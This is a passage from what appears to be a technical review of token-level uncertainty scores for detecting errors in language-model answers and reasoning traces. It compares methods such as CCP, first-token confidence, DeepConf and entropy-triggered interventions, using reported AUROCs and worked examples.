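TokenSAR's gain was modest. Duan and colleagues tested four chat models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. TokenSAR's average AUROC was 0.678, compared with 0.675 for summed surprisal and 0.644 for mean surprisal. The full SAR method reached 0.724, but nearly all of its advantage came from comparing five sampled answers with one another. That comparison reached 0.727 without relevance weights.

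TokenSAR did less well in a later study by Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, which tested six models on three sets of factual questions. It did worse than perplexity in 17 of the 18 combinations and tied in the other. Duan and colleagues had averaged the score over sampled answers and graded by word overlap, whereas Cao and colleagues scored a single greedy answer and had GPT-4.1 grade it. Removing tokens may also be a poor way to measure relevance in names. If the answer is "Barack Obama", deleting "Barack" hardly changes the meaning, but any uncertainty about which president to name would appear at that token.

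Duan and colleagues found that irrelevant tokens account for most of the uncertainty, but they added up the uncertainty of all tokens at each level of relevance, and most tokens have low relevance. Irrelevant tokens could therefore have a large total even if each one is less uncertain than a typical relevant token. A top-K score depends on which individual tokens are most uncertain, and we can't tell that from the totals.

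### Discounting uncertainty about wording

Fadeeva and colleagues' method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), changes how uncertain each word counts as being. It substitutes the model's most likely alternatives for the word, one at a time. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, then compares each new version with the original. CCP treats an alternative that implies the original as having the same meaning, and one that contradicts it as a different answer to the same question. It ignores an alternative that does neither, on the assumption that it begins a different kind of claim. The formula is:

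CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

Suppose a model writes "She graduated in painting". The table gives two invented sets of probabilities for the last word.

| Next word | Unsure which fact to give | Unsure what she studied |
|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| art | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| sculpture | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| acting | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 0 |
| London | 0.15 | 0 |

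The surprisal of "painting" is 1.05 in both columns. If the inference model treats "art" as equivalent to "painting", CCP is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 in the first column and 0.45/1.00 = 0.45 in the second. The uncertainty of a whole claim is one minus the product of its words' CCPs. Function words such as "of" always have a CCP of 1, so they never add uncertainty.

In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples, a biography of Madonna gives the wrong number of Grammy awards. CCP flags that number, while a score based on the raw probabilities flags a true claim. They report that CCP beat their baselines on biographies written by seven models in four languages. In preliminary tests of the baselines, they found that the highest token entropy in a claim was a noticeably better score than the average. Scoring a claim by its most uncertain token may therefore work reasonably well, although Vashurin and colleagues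 later found little difference between maximum entropy and perplexity on single claims.

Cao and colleagues' semantic token clustering has the same aim but needs no inference model. It sorts the vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of tokens with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. One cluster in Llama-3-8B includes "TV", "television" and "televis". When the model generates a token, the method adds up the probabilities of all tokens in its cluster, so "TV" at 0.5 and "television" at 0.4 count as 0.9. It also adds the probability of any token that matches the beginning of the text the model went on to write, such as "tele" when that text is "television". The response's uncertainty is one minus the product of these combined probabilities. The clusters are the same in every context, so a word with two meanings may be grouped with the wrong neighbours.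 The method leaves numerals out of the clusters because numerals with similar embeddings have different values.

These are the average AUROCs over Cao and colleagues' six models:

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.721 | 0.872 | 0.689 |
| TokenSAR | 0.701 | 0.856 | 0.663 |
| Response probability | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.718 |
| CCP | 0.788 | 0.883 | 0.735 |
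| Semantic token clustering | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.745 |

CCP and clustering both multiply probabilities across the response, so the fairest baseline is the response's ordinary probability, which is also such a product. Both methods beat this baseline for every model on every dataset, by about 0.01 to 0.04 on average. Clustering did slightly better than CCP and added 98% less computing time.

This is fairly good evidence that uncertainty about wording makes ordinary scores worse. It doesn't show that a few tokens are enough, because both methods still count every content word. They also don't fully handle questions that have several right answers. "Camel" and "fox" have different meanings, so clustering will not usually combine them even if either is a correct example of a desert animal. LogTokU tries to handle this case using the size of the logits, as in Ma and colleagues' president example.

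### The first token of the answer

Position is a simpler way to choose a token. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows* (2026), use only the first token of a short answer that carries content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:". They argue that the model often commits itself to a particular name or value at this point. Their confidence score takes the 100 most likely candidates for that token, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and computes the entropy H:

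first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It is 0.91 if one candidate has probability 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, and 0.70 if four candidates share the probability equally.

Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. The models answered from memory, and Qwen2.5-14B graded the answers. The main competing measure was semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that have the same meaning as the original one. First-word agreement is a cruder version that compares only the first word.

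| Dataset and model | First-token confidence | Semantic agreement | First-word agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.840 |
| PopQA, Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.735 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.831 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.752 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.632 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.725 |

The average AUROC was 0.820 for first-token confidence and 0.793 for semantic agreement, a sampling method that requires about 11 times as much generation. First-token confidence was significantly better in three of the six cases in paired tests, so Gabriel and Wang say that it matches semantic agreement rather than generally beating it. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests they mostly capture the same information.

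The score also doesn't seem to be just a measure of answer length. On PopQA, its correlation with length almost disappeared once Gabriel and Wang controlled for whether the answer was correct. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral.

This makes a strong case for the first token as a score that takes little compute on short factual questions. But Gabriel and Wang did not test the sequence's probability, and they don't report perplexity or the least certain token, so we don't know whether the rest of the answer would have added useful information. The first token beat semantic agreement, but a score that uses every token might have done so too. In Cao and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, perplexity, which uses every token, beat semantic entropy, a related sampling method, by an average of 0.039 AUROC. The two studies used different prompts and graders, so their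 AUROCs aren't directly comparable.

The result also doesn't separate the effect of choosing a token by position from the effect of choosing it by uncertainty. When a short answer is just a name, the first token is often also the least certain. If the model began with "The capital of Australia is", the two methods would pick different tokens, and the first-token score would depend on "The". Gabriel and Wang caution that their findings may not carry over to long texts, other languages, larger models or questions with supporting documents. Their method would probably also work less well on questions with several right answers, since the probability would be split at the token it uses.

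### Tracing attention back from the answer

When a model reasons before answering, the tokens of its final answer are easy to find, but its confidence in them can be misleading. The model may be confident about the result of a written calculation even if it made a mistake several lines earlier. In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) try to find the earlier tokens on which the answer depends.

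Their method, UQAC, uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. UQAC starts from the answer and picks up to three earlier tokens with the largest combined weights. It then repeats the process from those tokens until it finds no new ones in the reasoning. Models tend to attend strongly to nearby tokens regardless of meaning, so UQAC reduces the weights of the most recent ones. It keeps at most ten tokens from the resulting chain, choosing those whose logits are most similar to the answer's. It then estimates the answer's probability by summing the joint probability of answer and chain over the original chain and about six variants, each with one token changed.

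Li and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, on the harder MATH problems and on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability, whole response | 0.611 | 0.690 | 0.593 |
| Joint probability, whole response | 0.667 | 0.790 | 0.636 |
| Joint probability, answer tokens only | 0.607 | 0.739 | 0.661 |
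| UQAC | 0.613 | 0.695 | 0.667 |

UQAC does about as well as the whole-response mean on mathematics and clearly better on BBH, which is some evidence that a few tokens can be enough. However, the answer tokens alone do nearly as well as UQAC on GSM8K and BBH, and better on MATH, so tracing attention back through the reasoning adds little to the AUROC. The joint probability of the whole response does best on mathematics, but Li and colleagues attribute this to wrong solutions being longer.

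UQAC's main advantage is calibration, meaning how closely a confidence score matches the actual chance of being right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.28 for UQAC and 0.42 for the whole-response mean. However, simply rescaling a score can also improve calibration, without changing which answers rank as riskiest.

Li and colleagues note that models typically give the tokens in the chain probabilities above 0.99. If attention identifies the tokens the answer depends on, most of them would be too certain to be included in a top-K score. But large attention weights don't prove that a token caused the answer, and they did not compare their chain with the ten most uncertain tokens.

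### Uncertain tokens compared with answer tokens

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) come closest to directly comparing selection by uncertainty with selection by meaning, using the same kind of token score for both. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, they score responses with LogTokU, averaging over the ten least reliable tokens, and describe a variant that averages over semantically important tokens instead. However, they report no AUROC for the variant.

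They do report a related comparison using probes. A probe is a small classifier that uses a token's hidden state, the numbers that represent the token inside the model, to predict whether a response is correct. Zhou and colleagues trained probes on tokens chosen in different ways and tested them on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and mathematics problems with three models, Fanar1-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B. The table shows each method's average AUROC across the nine combinations of dataset and model.

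| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| LogTokU, ten least reliable tokens | 0.674 |
| Mean log-probability, all tokens | 0.685 |
| Probe on the token with the highest or lowest epistemic uncertainty | 0.724 |
| Probe on the exact answer tokens | 0.754 |
| Probe on the final token | 0.768 |
| Probe on an average of several tokens | 0.768 |

The probe on the answer tokens beat the probe on the token chosen by uncertainty in seven of the nine cases. This favours choosing tokens by meaning, but the comparison isn't quite fair. GPT-4o was shown the correct answer when it picked out up to three answer tokens, and the probe averaged their hidden states, whereas the uncertainty-based probe used only one token. The token chosen by uncertainty could also be the *most* confident one in the response, so the result doesn't purely test the most uncertain token.

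The final token did as well as the average of several tokens, even though Zhou and colleagues tried several subsets for that average and reported the best. A probe can therefore need only one token, chosen by position alone. But a hidden state can carry information from everything before it, so the final token's probability, or any other small set of probabilities, may not be enough.

We can learn little about choosing tokens from the two methods without probes. LogTokU beat the mean log-probability in only three of the nine cases, but the two scores use different formulas as well as different tokens. Zhou and colleagues also told the models to answer as concisely as possible, and LogTokU, which uses the ten least reliable tokens, uses every token in a response of ten or fewer.

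To separate the effect of how many tokens are used from the effect of how they are chosen, researchers would need to apply one token score to longer responses and keep the same number of tokens each time, chosen by uncertainty, by meaning, by position and at random. If the tokens chosen by meaning predicted wrong answers as well as the mean over the whole response did, and the most uncertain tokens did not, then a few tokens would be enough, but a top-K score would select the wrong ones.

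## Low-confidence passages in long reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a few uncertain ones hardly affect its mean uncertainty. Some researchers therefore score whole low-confidence passages. Others change individual tokens to see whether the final answer changes. That is a different test, because a token can determine the answer without helping to predict whether that answer is wrong.

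### Where the uncertainty lies

Wang and colleagues found that a small share of the tokens in a reasoning trace accounts for most of the uncertainty. The pattern is fairly stable. After reinforcement learning, 87% of the positions in a Qwen3-14B model's most uncertain fifth were also in the original model's most uncertain fifth. But their main experiment was about training rather than error detection.

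Uncertain tokens also come in clusters. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, divided responses into blocks and found that entropy stayed low throughout 57% of the blocks on HumanEval. If uncertain tokens were spread evenly, passages would differ little, and scoring them separately would add little information.

To study what uncertain tokens do, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, classified tokens in solutions to mathematics problems by a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. They separated planning words such as "suppose", "therefore" and "wait" from the numbers and symbols of the calculation, and left out tokens that fit neither group. Planning words were 1.9% of the classified tokens but 15.8% among the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy.

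### DeepConf

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, proposed DeepConf, a method that looks for the least confident passages of a trace. It starts from a token confidence score, the average surprisal of the n most likely candidates at a position:

C = −(1/n) Σ ln p

A *high* value means that the model is confident. If one candidate has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the three unlikely candidates have large surprisals, so C is 3.46 with n = 4. If all four have 0.25, C is 1.39, the lowest possible value. Like entropy, the score doesn't depend on which token the model generates.

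DeepConf averages token confidence over overlapping windows of 2,048 consecutive tokens, with roughly one window for each token in the trace. Fu and colleagues score each trace by its lowest window average or by the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages. They also test the average over the final 2,048 tokens, because a trace that ends with low confidence may have a wrong answer even if it started with high confidence. The baseline is the mean confidence over the whole trace.

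Fu and colleagues used these confidence scores as weights when traces voted on the final answer. For each problem, they generated 4,096 traces and drew 512 at random for the vote. In some tests, they kept only the most confident 10% of those 512 before voting, which left about 51 traces. They repeated each test 64 times with fresh draws from the same 4,096 traces.

### Giving the mean the same filter

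On HMMT25, a set of 30 problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, DeepSeek-8B is more accurate with the mean than with the lowest-confidence 10% of windows when both use the same filter. The main results apply the filter only to the windows, which reach 79.5%, compared with 69.9% for the mean. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues also apply the filter to the mean, and its accuracy rises to 84.3%.

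The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote and of votes among the most confident 10% of traces. AIME and BRUMO are also mathematics competitions.

| Model and problems | Majority vote | Mean of whole trace | Lowest 10% of windows | Final 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.6 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME25 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT25 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
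| Qwen3-32B, AIME24 | 85.3 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BRUMO25 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |
| Average of all 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

The filter produces nearly all of the improvement. Without it, weighting votes by mean confidence gives the same average accuracy as a majority vote, 83.0%. With it, using mean confidence is more accurate than using the least confident 10% of windows in 12 of the 23 combinations of model and benchmark, less accurate in eight and equally accurate in three.

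Filtering doesn't always help. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on HMMT25 barely changes under any of the scores, and selecting traces by their lowest-confidence windows lowers GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on BRUMO25 by nearly four points. Filtering by mean confidence causes the largest drop, more than 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT25. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems where the model is confident in a wrong answer.

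Most of these differences amount to very few problems. Each problem on HMMT25 counts for 3.3 points, so the mean's 4.8-point lead with DeepSeek-8B is less than two problems. The 64 repetitions reduce the effect of chance in which traces vote, but they don't make the sample of problems larger.

The single lowest window has an average accuracy of 84.4%, slightly better than the lowest 10%. But its accuracy falls to 84.0% with windows of 1,024 tokens and to 83.5% with windows of 512, which is below the 83.9% for the mean. If a few tokens provided most of the evidence, narrower windows should do better.

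DeepConf averages confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens, so it responds to long stretches of low confidence, whereas Pathak and colleagues' score picks out individual tokens. If C falls by 10 at a single token, the average of its window falls by only 0.005. Fu and colleagues' token counts imply that DeepSeek-8B's traces on HMMT25 averaged about 29,000 tokens. In a trace of that length, the lowest 10% of windows would cover at least 4,700 tokens, or 16% of the trace, even if they were all next to one another.

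Voting accuracy is also an indirect measure of error detection. Voting compares traces of the *same* problem, so a score that only tracks problem difficulty doesn't improve the vote. Such a score can still have a high AUROC, because AUROC is usually computed across different problems. Fu and colleagues show that confidence in the lowest windows and the final stretch separates right from wrong HMMT25 traces more clearly than mean confidence, but they pool all 30 problems in their plots and give no AUROCs for them.

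The better argument for windows is that they let a system abandon a trace as soon as confidence in the current window falls below a threshold. On HMMT25, stopping early reduced the number of tokens that DeepSeek-8B generated by 57%, but accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.6%. Qwen3-32B generated 31% fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy.

### Shorter windows

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, do report AUROCs. Their method, ReASC, accepts a model's first response to a problem if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise keeps sampling until one answer has a clear lead. They measure token confidence much as DeepConf does, except that they average over the whole vocabulary, and they use windows of only 128 tokens. They compared four scores for telling correct responses from incorrect ones:

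| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean of the whole response | 0.801 |
| Average of all windows | 0.823 |
| Lowest 10% of windows | 0.860 |
| Final stretch | 0.699 |

The lowest windows clearly perform better, but not all of their advantage comes from picking out the least confident passages. Averaging all windows uses every token, as the plain mean does, yet beats it by 0.022. Tokens near the start and end of a response fall into fewer windows, so this average gives them less weight, which seems to help in this experiment. The poor result for the final stretch suggests that the end of a response is less informative, perhaps because a model is equally confident when it restates a right or a wrong answer.

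Kim and colleagues also varied the window size on MATH problems. These are the AUROCs for the lowest 10% of windows, with one column for each window size in tokens:

| Model | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.867 | 0.862 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.714 | 0.728 | 0.744 | 0.741 | 0.736 | 0.725 |

For both models, AUROC peaks at or near a window of 128 tokens and falls as the windows get shorter. The sweep stops at 32 tokens, so it doesn't test single tokens, but the trend suggests they would do worse. This pattern resembles Qiao and colleagues' finding that, on longer texts, averaging over a few neighbouring words works better than taking the least certain word.

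These windows may also be large relative to the responses. Kim and colleagues estimate compute from the number of tokens generated, and their estimates imply that Gemma's responses on MATH500 averaged about 390 tokens. The lowest 10% of 128-token windows would then cover at least 150 tokens, nearly 40% of such a response. A 768-token window would usually contain the whole response, so its score would equal the mean. Yet its AUROC is 0.862, while the mean's is 0.801 in the other comparison. The two experiments therefore probably used different responses, and the AUROC advantage of short windows over the mean may be closer to 0.01 or 0.02 than to 0.06.

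ReASC works well for saving computation. With Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, it used 71% less computation than always generating 16 responses, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 92.0%. Most of that saving doesn't depend on confidence, though, because an older method that only counts how many responses agree saved 62.5%.

### Entropy where reasoning first fails

A short spike of uncertainty might mark the step where a trace goes wrong, even if windows and means do about equally well. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such spikes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's solutions to AMC and AIME competition problems. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro then judged whether each step was valid given the problem and the previous steps, and people checked its judgments. They defined a failure onset as an invalid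 step that directly follows a valid one.

Over 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces contained exactly one invalid step. After that step, the model typically kept reasoning coherently from the mistake. Incorrect traces also had many more steps than correct ones. This could plausibly cause dilution, because one bad step may be among hundreds that look normal.

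Average token entropy rose sharply at the onset compared with the neighbouring steps. Invalid steps overall also had significantly higher entropy than valid ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that uncertainty appears where errors occur. A high score for the whole trace is weaker evidence because it might only reflect a hard problem.

This is still far from showing that a spike predicts a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues measure entropy at known failures, but a detector has to use entropy to guess whether there was a failure. If a wrong trace has 50 steps, one of which is the onset, a detector that flags the five steps with the highest entropy raises at least four false alarms. Its usefulness also depends on how often correct traces contain equally high spikes, and Zhu and colleagues report no AUROC that would settle this. A detector trained on full traces might learn to distinguish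 the two kinds of spike, but a top-K score treats them alike.

Fu and colleagues' results suggest that early uncertainty is hard to use. When they kept the 10% of traces whose first tenth was most confident, average accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.9%, worse than an ordinary vote. They explain that early tokens mostly restate the problem and explore possible plans, so a model can evidently be uncertain early on for reasons that have little to do with whether it will succeed. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding, because the two studies used different models and many of Zhu and colleagues' onsets may come after the first tenth.

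### Changing one token at a time

Bigelow and colleagues tested whether a single token can change the final answer. At each position in a GPT-3.5 response, they substituted every alternative token with a sufficiently high probability, let the model finish the text many times, and recorded the final answers. They then tested statistically for sudden changes in the distribution of answers along the response.

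On one HotpotQA question, the model's most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. From that token on, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues found such forking tokens in many responses across seven tasks. Some were obviously relevant to the answer, such as the year in "The current year is 2021", but others were punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who".

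The experiment changed one token at a time and measured whether the answer changed, not whether accuracy improved. A forking token must be at least somewhat uncertain, since a position where the model gives one token nearly all the probability has no plausible alternative to try. But not every uncertain token is a fork. Bigelow and colleagues expected most of the likely substitutions to change only the wording, and a top-K score can't distinguish positions where that happens from forks.

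Lin and colleagues looked for critical tokens, which lead a solution towards a wrong answer. They trained one model on correct solutions to mathematics problems and another on incorrect ones, then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each token of a wrong solution. A token is likely to be critical if the model trained on incorrect solutions gives it a much higher probability than the other model does. In their example, the word "owed" is a critical token. Because this method selects tokens by the difference between the two trained models, it can select a token even where the original model's uncertainty was low.

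*Finding the Cracks* (2026) compared the effect of replacing critical tokens with that of replacing random ones. The researchers took 100 incorrect solutions from the MATH training problems and identified candidate critical tokens in the early steps using paraphrastic probing. In each of ten runs, they sampled 40% of the candidates, replaced them with alternatives and let the model continue. Accuracy improved significantly more than when they replaced random tokens. The random comparison is needed because every original solution was wrong, so any change could only raise accuracy or leave it at zero.

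### Intervening where the model is uncertain

Other experiments use entropy to decide where to intervene. In *Less is More* (2025), Yang and colleagues apply classifier-free guidance only at high-entropy tokens. The model makes a second prediction from a negative prompt, and the method moves the final probabilities away from it. Yang and colleagues report significantly better reasoning with very little extra computation.

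Guo and colleagues also found that wrong traces have higher entropy than right ones and that a small subset of high-entropy tokens accounts for the gap. This supports the hypothesis less directly than it seems to, because some of it is arithmetic. If half the tokens have near-zero entropy in both right and wrong traces, they can't contribute much to any difference in the average. The whole-response mean already includes the tokens that create the gap, so the finding doesn't show that dropping the other tokens would improve a score.

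Guo and colleagues use entropy to decide where a model should start regenerating its response. They build on an existing method, power sampling, which repeatedly regenerates part of a response and tends to keep versions that are more probable as a whole. The original method picks the restart point at random. Guo and colleagues skip blocks that have no high-entropy tokens. In other blocks, they restart just before an uncertain token, favoring the most uncertain positions. Each restart regenerates everything from that point to the end of the current 192-token block, not just the uncertain token.

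Their method had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on five of nine combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 75.8% on MATH500 and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original method across three benchmarks. Entropy thus seems to be a good guide to where retrying is worthwhile, partly because retrying at a near-certain token usually reproduces the same text.

Zhu and colleagues' method, GUARD, generates three 200-token continuations at the start of a reasoning step if the entropy of the step's first token is above the 90th percentile of the trace so far. One is the model's normal continuation, and the other two start with "Wait," and "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest mean entropy. When less than a fifth of the 10,000-token limit remains, it also ends the reasoning the next time the model is about to write "Wait".

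GUARD raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 36.2% to 45.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 51.3% to 59.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 61.8% to 71.3% for QwQ-32B. But most of the gain may have little to do with uncertain tokens. When Zhu and colleagues removed only the rule that ends late reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 53.0%, 1.7 points above the model without GUARD. Many ordinary traces probably hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test branching at randomly chosen steps, so it is unclear how much the entropy trigger contributes.

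### Correcting a weaker model's decisions

The most striking intervention is Shen and colleagues'. The small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, writes the solution, and a stronger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, occasionally supplies a single token before handing control back. To decide when to step in, the method measures the disagreement between the two models' next-token probabilities:

disagreement = −Σ p(small) ln p(strong)

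Disagreement is the average surprisal that the strong model would assign to tokens drawn from the small one. The strong model takes over if the disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold and is well above its average over the previous 64 tokens. Shen and colleagues set the threshold using 500 separate GSM8K problems. In a variant that needs less compute, they replaced disagreement with the small model's entropy.

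The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Each model had eight attempts at every problem. The last column gives the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

| How the replaced tokens were chosen | Share replaced | Accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, small model alone | 0% | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| At random | 10% | 17.7 | 42.0 |
| At random | 25% | 26.4 | 55.2 |
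| From the beginning of the response | 25% | 25.7 | 58.4 |
| By disagreement | 4% | 29.1 | 61.4 |
| By disagreement | 13% | 52.4 | 80.0 |
| By the small model's entropy | 8% | 65.8 | 87.2 |
| By the small model's entropy | 20% | 71.3 | 86.4 |
| All, strong model alone | 100% | 78.1 | 87.3 |

Replacing 4% of tokens, chosen by disagreement, helped more than replacing 25% chosen at random, which is strong evidence that the choice of tokens matters. Replacing tokens also rarely did harm. With 13% of tokens replaced, 152 of 400 problems went from no correct attempts to at least one, and only three went from at least one to none.

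The pattern was similar with Llama-3.1-8B as the weaker model, though it required replacing a larger share of tokens. Its accuracy rose from 4.6% to 55.4% when a reasoning model of the same size supplied about 20% of the tokens. On 50 graduate-level science questions, replacing 5% of Qwen3-0.6B-Base's tokens raised accuracy from 22.5% to 37.1%, still far below the strong model's 63.2%.

Small percentages can still mean many changed tokens, since 8% of a 5,000-token response is 400. The replacements also contain information that the small model lacked. A planning word from a stronger model may start a method that the small model can carry out but would not have chosen. The experiment therefore shows where help is most useful, but it doesn't show where a model working alone has made a mistake.

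Shen and colleagues did test error prediction as well. They averaged the 100 highest token entropies in each of the small model's responses, which is a top-K score with K = 100, and did the same with disagreement:

| Average of the 100 highest values | MATH500 AUROC | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.718 | 0.817 |
| Disagreement | 0.773 | 0.851 |

The most uncertain tokens clearly carry information about errors here. But Shen and colleagues give no AUROC for the whole-response mean, so the result doesn't show that the other tokens are unnecessary. Length may also have helped predict errors, since longer responses tend to get higher scores when K is fixed. In one of their examples, the small model gets a problem wrong and then repeats itself indefinitely.

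### Steering an outcome without predicting an error

Changing a token can have a large effect on accuracy even if its uncertainty doesn't predict whether the answer is wrong. Suppose a model can solve a geometry problem with algebra or with a diagram, and gives the first word of each method a probability of 0.5. Algebra leads to the right answer 90% of the time and the diagram 10% of the time. Forcing the model to use algebra would raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. But the token's entropy and surprisal are both 0.69 nats in every trace, whichever method the model uses, so each has an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting errors on this problem.

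If the model picks algebra with a probability of 0.8, entropy is still the same in every trace, at 0.50. Surprisal is now 0.22 when the model picks algebra and 1.61 when it picks the diagram, which makes it informative, with an AUROC of 0.83. If the model instead picks the diagram with a probability of 0.8, the more surprising choice, algebra, is the better one, and the AUROC of surprisal falls to 0.17. The choice of token affects the outcome equally strongly in all three cases.

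Entropy can still predict errors across problems if models are more uncertain on the ones they get wrong. But uncertainty about which method to use is harmless when both work. If algebra and the diagram each succeed 90% of the time, the token's entropy is as high as before, but the risk of error is only 10%. Intervening at such a token wastes a little effort, whereas with a top-K score, it would count as evidence of a wrong answer.

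Wang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its choices, separately for tokens with an entropy above 0.672 (roughly the top fifth) and for the rest. On AIME 2024 and 2025, making the high-entropy tokens moderately more random improved accuracy, and making them less random reduced it considerably. Extra randomness at the other tokens was much more harmful and could turn the output into nonsense.

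Shen and colleagues found that entropy was better than disagreement for choosing which tokens the strong model should replace. Replacing 8% of tokens chosen by entropy worked better than replacing 13% chosen by disagreement. But disagreement predicted wrong answers better on both datasets where they compared the two.

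## Methods that use the uncertainty of every token

A top-K score ignores the confident tokens, although Cui and colleagues' BioASQ sweep gave weak evidence that they carry some information about errors. The whole-response mean counts every token, but small differences between confident tokens barely affect it. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 adds only 0.04 to a token's surprisal, while a single token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Several methods therefore use all the tokens without averaging them.

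### Quantiles of the token probabilities

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues summarised a small model's answers by the quantiles of their token probabilities to decide which answers to pass on to a larger model. For each answer, the quantile at 0 is the lowest token probability and the quantile at 0.5 is the median. The quantile at 0.8 is higher than about 80% of the token probabilities, so it reflects how sure the model was of its more confident tokens.

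Here are three invented five-token answers:

| Answer | Token probabilities, lowest first | Mean surprisal | Top-K score, K = 2 | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.20, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.67 for every token | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The top-K score doesn't distinguish A from B, and the mean doesn't distinguish A from C. The median distinguishes all three, and a rule that uses several quantiles can also account for the shape of the distribution.

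Gupta and colleagues found that no single quantile worked well on every task, so they trained a small neural network to combine several. Its inputs are a fixed number of quantiles plus the sum and the mean of the log-probabilities. Except in translation, they trained it to predict whether the large model got a question right that the small one got wrong. They tested it on 17 datasets with two FLAN-T5 models. The table shows the percentage by which each rule beat passing questions to the large model at random, averaged over all possible shares of questions passed on.

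| Task | Minimum | Mean | Quantile at 0.8 | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −13.1 | +3.6 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | −2.0 | −0.3 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| German–French translation | +0.3 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| French–English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| SQuAD | +2.2 | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| TyDiQA, questions in Indonesian | +6.5 | +3.9 | 0.0 | +2.2 |

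The learned rule beat the mean on 12 of the 17 datasets and lost on three. It beat the minimum on nine and lost on five. The quantile at 0.8 needs no training. It beat both the minimum and the mean on four datasets, so the confident tokens seem to carry some information there. On French–English translation, however, it tended to pick out short outputs, so it may partly be measuring length.

The learned rule's large advantage on TriviaQA may have little to do with detecting errors. The two models together answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, so the large model must also have failed on most of the questions that the small one got wrong. The learned rule is trained not to send those questions to the large model, whereas the minimum can't distinguish them from questions that the large model could answer.

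The network did poorly in many cases even when Gupta and colleagues gave it the raw list of every token's probability, padded with zeros to a fixed length.

### Learning from the order of the tokens

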